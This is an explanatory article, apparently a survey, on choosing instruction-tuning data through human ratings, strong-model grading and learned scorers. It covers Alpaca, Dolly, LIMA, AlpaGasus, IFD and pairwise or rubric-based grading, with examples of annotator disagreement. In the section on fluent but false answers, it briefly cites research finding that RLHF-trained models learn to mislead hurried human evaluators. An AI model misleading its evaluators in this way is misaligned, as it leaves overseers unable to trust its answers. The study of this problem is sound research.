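# Choosing instruction-tuning data with human, strong-model and learned quality labels

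## Instruction tuning and the choice of training examples

A large language model first learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. After this pretraining, it can continue almost any passage, but it does not reliably do what a user asks. For example, it may respond to a question with more questions. Instruction tuning then trains the model on pairs of instructions and responses, which teaches it to follow requests. The resulting model is called the tuned model.

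Each training example holds an instruction, sometimes an input for the instruction to work on, and a response. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unleashing the Power of Data Tsunami*, a survey of the field, describe the usual procedure. Software wraps the parts in a template that marks which text is the request and which is the reply. The model then predicts the reply one token at a time, and training adjusts its weights to lower the following loss:

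loss(x) = − Σ log P(token | all earlier tokens), summed over the tokens of the response only

The instruction serves as context and does not contribute to the loss. The loss has no term for whether the response is correct, so training teaches the model to reproduce bad responses just as it does good ones.

*AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) includes three examples of varying quality from a well-known dataset. One asks for an English translation of "Bonne chance", and the response is "Good luck." Another asks whether a banana is an animal or a vegetable, and the response is "Animal: No, it's a vegetable." The third requests a company logo, and the response is only a placeholder for missing output. A model trained on the last two learns to contradict itself and to return nothing.

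### Where the examples come from

The pool is the full collection of examples from which a training set is selected. Two pools from early 2023 appear throughout the research on selection, and they differ in who wrote them.

*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to write its training examples. The group gave 175 human-written instruction-response pairs to OpenAI's text-davinci-003 as samples and had it produce new instructions and answers like them. This yielded 52,002 examples for less than $500. The group then tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA on all of them. In a blind comparison by five of the student authors, the tuned model won 90 times and text-davinci-003 won 89 times. Despite its faults, the data was evidently good enough to train a usable model, though the group noted that the model's answers tended to be short, as text-davinci-003's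 were.

Employees of the software company Databricks wrote the Dolly dataset. OpenAI's terms forbid using its models' output to train competitors, and Databricks wanted a dataset that businesses could use freely. According to Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023), the company turned the writing into a game for its 5,000 employees, who submitted instruction-response pairs and revised their colleagues' until they had about 15,000. The copy in TensorFlow's catalogue contains 15,014 pairs, in categories that include brainstorming, classification, summarization and question answering. The writers could consult Wikipedia, but Databricks advised them against using other web sources or generative AI, according to *A Survey on Data Selection for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). Databricks' chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, acknowledged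 to Tech Brew that the writers were mostly male employees of a technology company, with very few doctors or musicians among them.

The pool contains some poor examples even though people wrote it. For one Dolly instruction, about how to make a cup of spiced chai, the writer praised cardamom and loose black tea but gave no steps.

Other pools are made from older datasets. Wang and colleagues explain that researchers can use templates to turn existing language-processing datasets, such as tables of labelled sentences, into requests and answers. One such collection, P3, combines 170 datasets using 2,052 templates. Developers often merge whatever data is public. In *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023) built a pool of 100,000 examples this way from Alpaca (52,000), Dolly (15,000), the crowdsourced OpenAssistant conversations (10,000) and FLAN, a set of recast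 older tasks (23,000). They meant it to resemble the redundant, uneven data that developers usually have. For contrast, they assembled a second pool of about 300,000 examples from the training sets of the best open models of the time.

### The selection problem

Training on everything costs more and teaches the model the bad examples too. LIMA, a 2023 dataset of only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, had produced a capable tuned model, and this set many groups looking for a way to find such examples automatically. Liu and colleagues put the task formally. Let X = {x₁, x₂, …, xₙ} be the pool, where each xᵢ is one instruction-response pair. Let m be the selection budget, the number of examples that may be kept. Let Q(S) be the performance of the model after tuning on a subset S. The problem is then:

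choose S ⊆ X with |S| = m so that Q(S) is as large as possible

Nobody can find the best subset by trying them all, because learning Q(S) for a single subset requires tuning a model on it and testing the result. Chen and colleagues kept 9,229 of Alpaca's 52,002 examples, and the number of possible subsets of that size has more than 10,000 digits. Tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on 9,229 examples took them 14 minutes in one run on four high-end graphics processors.

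Even measuring each Alpaca example's contribution by leaving it out and retraining on the rest is impractical. It would take 52,002 runs of about 80 minutes each, or nearly eight years on the same machine. The results would also apply only when an example is used alongside all the others, and its value in a small subset could be quite different.

Researchers therefore replace Q(S) with a number q(x) that is easier to obtain, computed or judged separately for each example, and use it to select the data. When q(x) expresses how good an example is, it is a quality label. Qin and colleagues describe the simplest rule, which sorts the pool by q(x) and takes the top m examples, maximising the sum of q(x) over the chosen set. A second rule, which Chen and colleagues used, keeps every example at or above a threshold, so the size of the set depends on the threshold. A third rule draws examples at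 random with probability proportional to q(x), so weaker examples can still be chosen.

Using quality labels as a substitute for training value assumes that a high label means a high training value, which has to be tested and does not always hold. Adding up separate scores also assumes that each example's value is independent of the others. However, two nearly identical translations of "Bonne chance" would both receive full marks, and the second would teach the model almost nothing. Many methods therefore add a diversity step, which spreads the selection over different topics or tasks.

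### Who or what supplies the label

Human labelling is the oldest method. An annotator reads an instruction and its response, then scores the pair against a rubric (written criteria and a scale) or says which of two responses is better. Sometimes a curator keeps or discards examples without scoring them. LIMA was largely hand-picked this way, and a volunteer project called Alpaca-cleaned went through the Alpaca data in a similar way.

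A strong model, meaning a large general-purpose language model, can also read and label the examples, using a rubric in its prompt. Chen and colleagues gave ChatGPT the instruction, the input and the response, and asked it to score accuracy from 0 to 5 on the first line and explain the score below. The strong model needs no extra training, but it must process every example in the pool.

A learned scorer is a model, usually a small one, trained on existing quality labels to predict the labels of new examples. The training labels may come from people or from a strong model. Liu and colleagues had ChatGPT write and score several variants of each of 2,000 Alpaca examples. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA to reproduce the scores, so that it could grade the rest of the pool without further calls to ChatGPT. A reward model is a learned scorer trained on comparisons between responses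 to give the preferred response the higher score.

### Signals from inside a model

Many papers select examples using quantities computed as a model processes the text, rather than human or machine judgments of quality. These methods compete with quality labels, and experiments often include both.

Perplexity is the exponential of a model's average loss per token on a text, so it is high when the model predicts the text poorly. Liu and colleagues found that the responses with the highest perplexity were typically very short, so perplexity may be a poor measure of difficulty even though it seems a natural one. When they tuned a model on the 6,000 highest-perplexity examples from their uneven pool, it scored 1.89 on a test of conversational ability, compared with 4.93 for a model tuned on random examples.

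Instruction-following difficulty, or IFD, corrects for responses that are hard to predict whatever the request. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, defined it as the ratio of two average losses on the same response:

IFD = loss with the instruction shown ÷ loss without it

If a model's average loss on a response is 2.0 without the instruction and 1.0 with it, the IFD is the ratio of the second to the first, 0.5, and the instruction helped a great deal. At an IFD of 0.95, the instruction hardly helped, which Li and colleagues read as a sign that the model has yet to learn how to follow this kind of request. They keep the pairs with the highest values below 1. They discard pairs above 1 as probable mismatches, because the instruction makes the response harder to predict. The IFD depends on the model that computes it, and they used the model to be tuned, after one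 brief pass over 1,000 varied examples.

Later work has altered and questioned the IFD measure. *T-SHIRT* (2025) counts only the informative tokens of the response and favours examples whose neighbours also score well. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (Han and Huang, 2026) measured how much placing an example in the prompt lowers the IFD of related examples. Difficult examples tended to lower it less, which casts some doubt on the practice of choosing the most difficult ones.

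The gradient of an example is the direction in which training on it would move the model's weights. Gradient selection keeps the examples whose direction would most improve performance on a target task. The best-known method, LESS (2024), compresses the gradients to make comparing them practical. *Query-based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning* (2026) reports that LESS matches the performance of the full dataset with 5% of the data when selecting for a particular task.

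An embedding is a list of numbers that places a text in a space where similar texts lie close together. Embedding selection uses the distances between examples to pick a varied or representative subset, and diversity steps usually rely on it. Liu and colleagues, for instance, consider examples from the highest score down and add one only if it lies far enough from everything already chosen. Variety alone does not seem to be enough. When Li and colleagues grouped the Alpaca data by embedding and sampled from every group, with no other criterion, the tuned models were about as good as those trained on randomly chosen examples.

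The line between labels and signals is partly a matter of convention. *Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning* (2025) separates methods that need an additional model to filter the data from those that use the model being tuned. That split affects cost, but it would group many embedding methods with the labellers, since a separate model often computes the embeddings. For comparing labellers, it is more useful to distinguish methods by whether they assess the response against a standard. A reward model does this, however crudely, whereas perplexity and IFD can give a true response and a false one the same value if both are fluent.

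### How researchers compare tuned models

Every selection method is judged by the tuned model, and Q can be measured in several ways. Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks with automatic marking, such as MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and HumanEval (short programming problems). They are easy to repeat, but most test knowledge and reasoning more than the ability to answer an open request well.

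For open-ended requests, researchers usually give the same instructions to two tuned models and compare the answers. Li and colleagues drew 100 instructions from five test sets and had three people judge each comparison as a win, a tie or a loss, with the majority deciding the result. The model tuned on the 5% of Alpaca selected by IFD won 49 comparisons against the model tuned on the full dataset, tied 25 and lost 26.

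More often a judge model, commonly GPT-4 in the early studies, scores both answers from 1 to 10. Such judges tend to favour an answer for its position in the prompt, so both Li and colleagues and Chen and colleagues run each comparison twice with the order reversed. A model wins if it comes out ahead both times, or ahead once and level once. One victory and one defeat make a tie, as do two draws. Anything worse is a loss. The counts then go into a single winning score:

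winning score = (wins − losses) ÷ all comparisons + 1

A score of 1 means the two models are even. The score for the human comparison above is 1.23. Since 23 wins and 77 ties would also give 1.23, it is useful to report the numbers of wins, ties and losses alongside the score. Using a model as the judge also risks circularity when it favours the same qualities as the labeller that chose the data.

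Which training set gives better results can depend on the test. Li and colleagues compared a model trained on a selected 5% of a dataset with one trained on the full dataset. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed OpenAI model, the 5% model scored 34.74 and the full-data model scored 26.46. On MMLU, which uses exam questions, the 5% model scored lower, at 36.51 against 41.73.

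The choice of baseline also matters. Many studies compare a model tuned on the selected subset with one tuned on the full pool, which tests whether leaving out the other examples hurts performance. Testing whether the labels helped requires a random baseline, a model tuned on the same number of examples drawn at random. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, models tuned on a random 5%, 10% or 15% of Alpaca all did worse than the model tuned on the full dataset, so using fewer examples was not in itself an advantage on that pool.

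## Quality labels from people

Papers on instruction tuning use "human labelling" for four different jobs: writing examples, picking them, revising them, and rating or comparing them. Writing produces no label, and the other three each produce a different kind.

A person who writes an example adds to the pool without grading anything, so finding the best of the Databricks employees' pairs still requires a labeller. A person who picks examples approves each one but usually keeps no record of the rejects. A person who revises an example leaves two versions, of which the second is presumably better. Only rating and comparing produce explicit labels, and a preference may come with a strength, such as "slightly" or "much" better. Several people can rate the same example, which makes it possible to measure how far they agree.

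### LIMA and selection by hand

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on exactly 1,000 examples to test the idea that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and tuning mainly teaches it a style of answering. Their dataset became the standard case of choosing data by hand, although they picked rather little of it one example at a time.

| Source | Examples | How the group obtained them |
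|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 400 | Automatic filters on votes, length and style |
| wikiHow | 200 | A draw by category, then by article |
| Reddit's WritingPrompts forum | 150 | Picked by hand from the most upvoted posts |
| Super-Natural Instructions, a set of recast tasks | 50 | One random example from each of 50 chosen tasks, some lightly edited |
| The researchers | 200 | Written from scratch |

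The group used votes from users of Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, as the quality label. They took highly rated questions and kept the top answer if it had a score of at least 10. They dropped answers that were under 1,200 or over 4,096 characters, were written in the first person, or referred to other answers. They also wrote 200 responses themselves, aiming for a uniform tone, and many of these acknowledge the question before answering it.

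Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers to 300 test prompts with those of commercial models from April 2023. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Claude's in 46%, Bard's in 58% and text-davinci-003's in 65%. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a model of the same size tuned on all 52,000 Alpaca examples. The researchers graded 50 of LIMA's answers themselves, rating 25 as excellent and six as failing to meet the request.

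The comparison between LIMA and Alpaca makes it hard to separate the effect of careful selection from that of careful writing, because the datasets differed in both. People wrote LIMA's responses, which were longer and more consistent in style, whereas text-davinci-003 wrote Alpaca's. A smaller experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of selection. Zhou and colleagues tuned one 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange answers and another on 2,000 unfiltered ones, and ChatGPT rated the first about half a point more helpful on a six-point scale. People had written both sets, so the gain came from the filter. But the filter selected for length and an impersonal style as well as for votes, and ChatGPT may just have given longer answers higher ratings.

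In *SelectLLM*, Parkar, Kim and colleagues (2024) separate choosing examples from writing answers more cleanly, though a model does the choosing. Their method selects instructions before anyone has answered them and leaves the answers to people. To test it on Dolly, they showed ChatGPT only the instructions, had it pick 3,000, and tuned a model on the answers that Databricks employees had already written. The tuned model scored 6.12 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, against 5.44 for a random 3,000. When Llama 3.1 70B picked the instructions, the score was 3.36. Databricks employees had written the answers in all three cases, so the choice of examples alone can raise or lower the score considerably.

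### The expert-revised Alpaca set

For *CoachLM* (2023), Liu, Tao and colleagues recruited 17 language professionals, including translators, editors and technical writers, with an average of eleven years' experience. The experts examined 6,000 pairs drawn at random from Alpaca and excluded 1,088 of them. The most common reason was an unusable input, such as a link in place of an article. Another 27.7% of the exclusions were too specialised for the experts, including a request for the chords of an E minor scale. The experts rewrote 2,301 of the remaining pairs, nearly half.

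The experts followed a guideline with nine dimensions and a scale from 0 to 100. An unsafe response could score at most 40, and one with a basic flaw, such as a factual error or an omission, at most 80. The top 20 points were for richness and a warm, personal tone. Experts had to keep revising an instruction-response pair until it would score at least 95, so even a correct, relevant answer needed rewriting if it was plain. Accordingly, 43.7% of the changes to responses mainly added angles, explanations or reasoning, while only 6.7% mainly corrected facts, calculations or lapses of common sense.

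Ge, Liu and colleagues (2024) turned the set into quality labels in *Clustering and Ranking*. They treated the original text as GPT's preference and the revision as the experts', so each pair counted as a comparison that the revision won. They report 3,751 pairs, more than the 2,301 in the original paper, possibly because they used a later version of the set. They kept 2,541 pairs in which the original and revision clearly differed, and trained a small scorer on them.

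These labels mostly reflect a preference for fuller and better-presented answers, so they give a scorer few examples of a true statement being preferred to a false one. They also depend on the reviser's opinion of their own work, although a senior colleague checked the results. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI's contractors typically gave the critiques they had written higher scores than independent raters did.

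Still, the revisions seem to have improved the data. When Liu, Tao and colleagues put the revised pairs back into the full Alpaca set, the tuned model's win rate against reference answers on 150 new instructions rose from 48.0% to 52.0%, counting each tie as half a win. The judge was PandaLM, a small open model trained for such comparisons.

### How far annotators agree

Raw agreement can look better than it is, because two people who choose at random between two responses will agree half the time. Researchers therefore often report kappa, which corrects for chance:

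κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. With chance agreement at 50%, kappa is (0.714 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5, or about 0.43. Kappa was higher for law and regulation (0.50) than for the arts (0.35).

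Zhou and colleagues measured agreement between annotators on 50 comparisons, giving half a point when only one of the two called a tie, and did not correct for chance. Crowd workers agreed with each other 82% of the time and the researchers 78% of the time, so knowing the project well did not produce more agreement.

Some datasets report much higher agreement, partly because their makers discard ratings or examples on which annotators disagree. NVIDIA collected up to five ratings per response for *HelpSteer2* (2024). Kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 in the first round to 0.706 after the company removed unreliable annotators and kept only the three ratings closest to one another. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which describes a larger successor, reports 0.890 after also dropping examples on which even the closest three annotators were far apart. These figures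 use a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, included every individual annotation and found a kappa of 0.389 for preferences in HelpSteer2 and 0.268 in MultiPref, another comparison dataset. A figure like 0.890 is therefore a poor guide to how often two people would agree on a new example.

In the HelpSteer2 cases, 44% of disagreements between annotators involved the length of the answer, 32% its format and 22% an ambiguous request, while 24% involved errors in a response. (A disagreement can have several causes.) Most of these disagreements are differences in taste, which more careful annotators would not remove. Filtering or a majority vote hides them and makes the label look more certain than the annotators were.

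People are not very consistent with themselves either. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that when ten participants repeated earlier comparisons after three days, they preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 cases. This rate was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but it suggests that weak preferences make noisy labels and that preference strength is worth recording.

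### Experts, crowd workers and hard material

Crowd workers are members of the public whom researchers recruit through online platforms, usually after a short screening. Their judgments can differ systematically from those of experts. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared the two groups on replies to people describing personal troubles. In 48% of the conversations where experts found the reply dismissive, at least one crowd worker thought it validated the person's feelings or showed understanding. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), a study of text classification, crowd workers agreed less with the original human coders than language models did.

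Pooling labels from several crowd workers can help a lot. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) used German speakers to label hate speech on TikTok. The workers agreed only moderately with each other, but an independent expert agreed with their majority label on 88.3% of 120 items, and on 96.3% of the items where the workers were unanimous. Pooling probably works best when each worker can understand the item, since people who cannot read a proof will not judge it well by majority vote.

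Labeling hard material requires experts, but their labels vary widely. In *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026), medical experts judged whether answers stated particular claims. Their agreement, on a chance-corrected scale similar to kappa, was 0.53 overall and ranged from 0.75 on sepsis to 0.20 on immunology, though the immunology figure is based on only 16 claims. *ProfBench* (2025) recruited 38 professionals who had passed a test in their own field, and reviewers still judged that 41.4% of the professionals' grading criteria needed improvement.

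Experts' explanations may need more checking than their answers. *HLE-Verified* (2026) re-examined Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions written by specialists. Among the items that failed an initial check, reviewers found more answers than questions to be invalid or doubtful, and the written rationales were the weakest part. This matters for instruction tuning because a model often learns to reproduce the whole explanation.

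### Fluent but false answers

Researchers often treat human labels as the ground truth for judging other labellers. This is reasonable for tone or format, where quality is mostly a matter of what people like, but a factual claim can be false even if every annotator approves of it. Chen and colleagues argue that people are unreliable judges of factual accuracy because stronger models write "eloquent but incorrect responses" with errors that are hard to spot. They used this argument to justify automatic grading and did not measure it, but other work largely supports them.

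In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), one group of crowd workers marked ten types of error in 900 texts, and another group scored the texts' overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Annotators also rated a response as less factual when the researchers had paired it with the wrong question. The pairing cannot change whether the response's statements are true, so a poor general impression seems to have affected the factual judgement.

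The researchers then prompted models to answer either cautiously or authoritatively, and checked a sample of the answers themselves. Crowd workers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers found, and the gap was larger for authoritative answers. The researchers' checks are an imperfect standard, but there is no obvious reason they would produce this pattern. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, also found that people with only a few minutes per answer accepted many wrong ones.

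The most direct evidence about training data comes from OpenAI, where McAleese and colleagues trained a model to criticise answers. It found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless". Most of those tasks did not involve code, although the group had trained the model on code. So a top human rating does not guarantee a correct response. The study does not show that a strong model would catch these errors when asked for a score, and this model sometimes reported problems that did not exist.

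### What expertise, time and guidelines can repair

Extra time helps annotators only if they know what to look for. McAleese and colleagues asked contractors with a median of five years' Python experience to review code containing deliberately inserted bugs. The contractors could run the code and consult manuals, and they took about 50 minutes per example, but they caught far fewer bugs than the models did. The researchers attributed this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, followed by gaps in their knowledge, such as unfamiliarity with particular Python libraries, and the difficulty of the bugs.

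For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang, Zeng and colleagues required annotators to have a relevant degree for science and mathematics, work experience for code, and fluency for other languages. They encouraged annotators to check facts on the web and asked for a short written reason with each preference. Reward models trained on these preferences did well on tests that involved distinguishing good responses from bad, but the study's design does not show how much each precaution contributed.

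A shared written guideline mainly reduces disagreement about what the task is. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three trained graders without a shared guideline each wrote their own rubrics, and their scores for one case ranged from 0% to 100%. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), better instructions raised the share of unanimous judgements about correctness from 0.61 to 0.75.

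Even a simple rubric leaves room for interpretation. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) gave non-experts criteria for checking pictures of equipment that blind people use. Two annotators agreed on 88% of the labels for a Braille notetaker but only 64% for a guide cane, because they lacked background knowledge that the rubric's designers had assumed. Annotators can also agree on the wrong thing. If a guideline rewards richness, as the Alpaca experts' guideline did, annotators who follow it will favour longer answers.

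### Annotators who use language models

Crowd workers may use language models to produce their labels. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a finding that 34% of participants on Prolific, a large recruitment platform, admit to using language models for open-ended questions. This figure applies most directly to people who write or revise examples, since those who only click a score have less reason to ask a model for help. Researchers can reduce model use, but not end it, by disabling pasting or showing the prompts as images. Wang, Zeng and colleagues banned language-model tools.

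Other projects deliberately show people a model's suggested label and ask them to approve it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested this on subjective labelling tasks with 410 annotators. Those who saw a model's suggestions worked no faster but felt more confident, and their labels moved towards the model's. Models scored much better against these labels than against labels from unaided people. A dataset made this way can overstate how much people and models agree, because the annotators may have partly copied the model.

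Model assistance worked better in the code reviews that McAleese and colleagues studied. Contractors who started with a model's critique wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone, and their reviews contained fewer invented bugs than the model's own critiques. They could check a suggested bug by running the program, whereas an annotator judging tone has no comparable test.

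## Quality labels from a strong language model

AlpaGasus popularised grading by a strong model in 2023 and is still a baseline for newer methods. These methods mostly change how many examples the grader is given at once: one in single grading, two in pairwise grading, and a whole batch in listwise grading.

### The AlpaGasus method

Chen and colleagues wrote a prompt template in which the quality to grade could be changed, and used it to have ChatGPT score Alpaca examples for accuracy from 0 to 5. The prompt stated that a higher score meant more accuracy but didn't describe what a 3 or a 4 should look like. ChatGPT gave scores in half-point steps. After looking at the distribution of scores, the researchers set the threshold at 4.5, which left 9,229 examples, about 18% of Alpaca.

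They then tuned LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on these examples. GPT-4 judged the answers to 730 instructions from four test sets. On every set, it rated the new models above models tuned on the full pool and models tuned on 9,000 random Alpaca examples.

Three people also compared the 13-billion-parameter AlpaGasus model with the 13-billion-parameter model tuned on all of Alpaca, using 160 prompts, 40 from each test set. By majority vote, AlpaGasus won 63 comparisons, tied 64 and lost 33, for a winning score of 1.19. This suggests that discarding the other examples did not make the model worse, but the study did not compare selection by ChatGPT's scores with random selection.

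The group also varied the amount of data. A threshold of 4.0 kept about 39,000 examples, and the resulting model beat the full-data model on two test sets but not on the other two. Models tuned on 3,000 or 6,000 examples drawn at random from the selected 9,229 were weaker than the model tuned on the whole selection, though about 6,000 examples were enough to match the full-data model.

Training time for the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 80 minutes to 14, almost exactly in proportion to the cut in data, so any subset of that size would have saved as much. The 14 minutes also exclude the time ChatGPT took to grade the data.

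The method also worked with other graders, criteria and pools. Claude 2 selected about 8,000 Alpaca examples, and a model tuned on them beat the full-data model on three of the four test sets. When the grading criterion was "helpfulness" instead of "accuracy", about 2,000 examples gave the same result. In both cases, the selected examples also outperformed an equal number of random ones.

On Dolly, the 4.5 threshold kept 2,996 examples, and GPT-4 judged the resulting model better than one tuned on the full dataset. ChatGPT's grades were also somewhat useful when a stronger model had written the responses. From a version of Alpaca with responses by GPT-4, ChatGPT selected 13,721 examples that trained a model about as good as the full set did, and markedly better than random examples did. However, the filter removed a disproportionate share of Alpaca's programming examples, which weakened the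 tuned model's coding.

### Why single grades bunch together

The threshold test shows how poorly ChatGPT's scores separated the examples. About 39,000 examples scored at least 4.0, but only 9,229 scored at least 4.5. Since the scores came in half-point steps, roughly 30,000 examples, well over half the pool, must have scored exactly 4.0. A developer choosing 20,000 examples would have to take more than half of them from this tied group, without being able to use the scores to choose among them.

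Part of the problem is that a grader who sees one example has nothing to compare it with. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that models rate single responses towards the top of the scale because most look good in isolation. The ratings were also unstable. When a model rated the same response ten times, at least one rating in five typically differed from its most common score. A half-point change would matter a great deal for AlpaGasus, whose threshold is half a point above the score its examples received most often.

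A wider scale and a newer model do not necessarily solve this. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 scored responses from 0 to 100, and 67% of pairs still tied. When asked directly which of two responses was better, GPT-5 almost always chose one, and its choices showed differences that the single scores did not. The paper also warns that comparison can amplify a grader's biases in some tasks.

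*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) found a similar pattern when models graded situations in a reinforcement-learning task rather than instruction-tuning data. Half of the pairs tied when the stronger of two graders scored each situation separately, compared with 2.7% when it ranked situations in a group. The stronger grader ranked more accurately than the weaker one, but its scores were less accurate because so many were at the extremes.

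Comparing two examples shows which is better but not whether either is good enough. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) notes that single scoring remains important for tasks that need an absolute judgement, such as marking a student's solution. Comparing every pair is also impractical, because a pool of n examples contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or about 1.35 billion for Alpaca.

### Pairwise comparison within clusters

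*TACOS* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of comparisons by pairing only examples on related topics. GPT-4o first tags each example with the intentions behind the request, which produces more than 50,000 tags for Alpaca. The method drops rare tags and merges overlapping ones until fewer than 6,000 remain, then uses the tags' embeddings to sort the examples into clusters. GPT-4 compares two examples from the same cluster, scores each from 1 to 100 and writes brief feedback. It then scores the pair again in the opposite order. The examples with the highest scores form the training set.

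The main experiments tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 on 1,000 Alpaca examples. The tuned model scored 4.17 out of 10 on MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge. A model tuned on the 1,000 examples that GPT-3.5 had scored highest, following AlpaGasus, scored 3.63. Models tuned on the 1,000 examples with the longest responses and on the full pool scored 3.96 and 3.74, respectively.

TACOS lost its advantage over AlpaGasus with a different base model, Mistral 7B, scoring 6.00 to AlpaGasus's 6.06. These experiments also have no random baseline, so they don't show how much either method improves on random selection.

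He and colleagues then changed one part of the method at a time and compared the full version's answers with each variant's, 2,060 times per variant. When the grader scored examples individually, still from 1 to 100, the full version won 1,345 comparisons, tied 169 and lost 546. When the grader compared pairs but scored them from 1 to 10, the full version won 1,586, tied 275 and lost 199. The narrower scale apparently hurt the results more than scoring examples individually did, probably because many examples shared the top scores, which made the choice of 1,000 partly arbitrary. But GPT-5's frequent ties suggest that a wide scale helps only if the grader uses many of its values.

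### Several criteria with anchored scales

Another way to separate examples is to grade several qualities and define each score. Dong, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this in *Aligning the Query Space* for a selection method called Greedy Information Projection (GIP). They asked GPT-4o to rate, from 0 to 5, the difficulty of each question and the coherence, accuracy and helpfulness of its answer.

Every score has an anchor, a short description of what earns it. For accuracy, a 2 means minor slips or partly met requirements, a 3 means fully correct apart from trivial issues, and a 5 means an authoritative answer that an expert could not fault. ChatGPT gave "Good luck" a 5 as a translation of "Bonne chance" under the AlpaGasus prompt. With these anchors, the same translation might earn only a 3, leaving higher scores for better answers.

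The sum of the four scores, from 0 to 20, is the quality label. GIP takes the example with the highest label, then lowers the scores of the rest according to how similar their embeddings are to it:

new score = old score − similarity to the chosen example × score of the chosen example

Suppose the chosen example has a score of 16. An example with a score of 15 and a similarity of 0.9 drops to 0.6, because it would add little. One with a score of 12 and a similarity of 0.2 drops only to 8.8, so it now ranks higher. GIP thus combines the quality label and the diversity step in a single rule.

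GIP ranks examples by the square of the remaining score, so it may still select an example with a low label. A poor example with a score of 5 and a similarity of 0.9 would fall to −9.4, which has a larger square than 8.8.

Dong and colleagues selected 1,000 Alpaca examples and tuned three models from the Mistral and Qwen3 families on them. They tested each model on MT-Bench with GPT-5 as the judge, on AlpacaEval, and on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. GIP's selection beat 1,000 random examples in all nine comparisons. The gains on MT-Bench were at most 0.17 points, while the largest gain on BBH was from 72.3 to 80.5. The 1,000 examples with the highest AlpaGasus scores beat the random ones in four of the nine comparisons, lost in four and tied in one.

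It is hard to tell how much the rubric contributed. A version of GIP without a grader, which scored each example by its similarity to the rest of the pool, beat the graded version in four of the nine results. Much of the improvement may come from avoiding near-duplicates.

### One example under three kinds of grading

One Alpaca instruction asks for a comparison of commercial and investment banks. According to the response, commercial banks take deposits, make loans and face more regulation, while investment banks trade securities for governments, companies and wealthy people. ChatGPT rated the response 4.0 for accuracy, with a comment that it needed more detail. A response about the uses of statistics in economics also received 4.0, with a similar comment. A list of non-alcoholic drinks that included milkshakes twice received 4.5. AlpaGasus selected examples by these scores, so it kept the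 drinks list and dropped the other two.

The table sets ChatGPT's grades beside scores that the GIP anchors might produce. The rubric scores are illustrative and do not come from GPT-4o.

| | Banks | Statistics | Drinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's single grade | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Coherence | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Accuracy | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Helpfulness | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Difficulty | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Sum of the four criteria | 10 | 10 | 8 |

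The banks answer loses a point for accuracy because it contrasts serving "customers" with serving governments and companies, which are customers too. The statistics answer loses a point for helpfulness because it doesn't name a statistical method. The drinks list now ranks last, mainly because its question is so easy, which a grade for accuracy alone cannot reflect. The banks and statistics answers still tie because adding up the scores hides their different faults.

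A pairwise comparison could break this tie. The two answers are close enough in topic to share a cluster, and a grader comparing them might score the banks answer 72 because it gives a reason for the difference in regulation, and the statistics answer 65 because it keeps returning to policy evaluation. The grader could also miss the confusion about customers, which appears in only one of the answers, and a preference for one answer would not show whether either example belongs in the training set.

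### Rubrics written for the task

A fixed rubric suits some training goals better than others. GIP's difficulty criterion, for example, would count against simple requests even if a developer wanted a model to handle them. *Agentic Instruction Data Selection* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents DataMaster, a system that writes a new rubric for each job. The user describes in ordinary language the data they want, such as correct, step-by-step mathematical solutions with checkable answers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 model, then inspects the pool and decides how to filter it.

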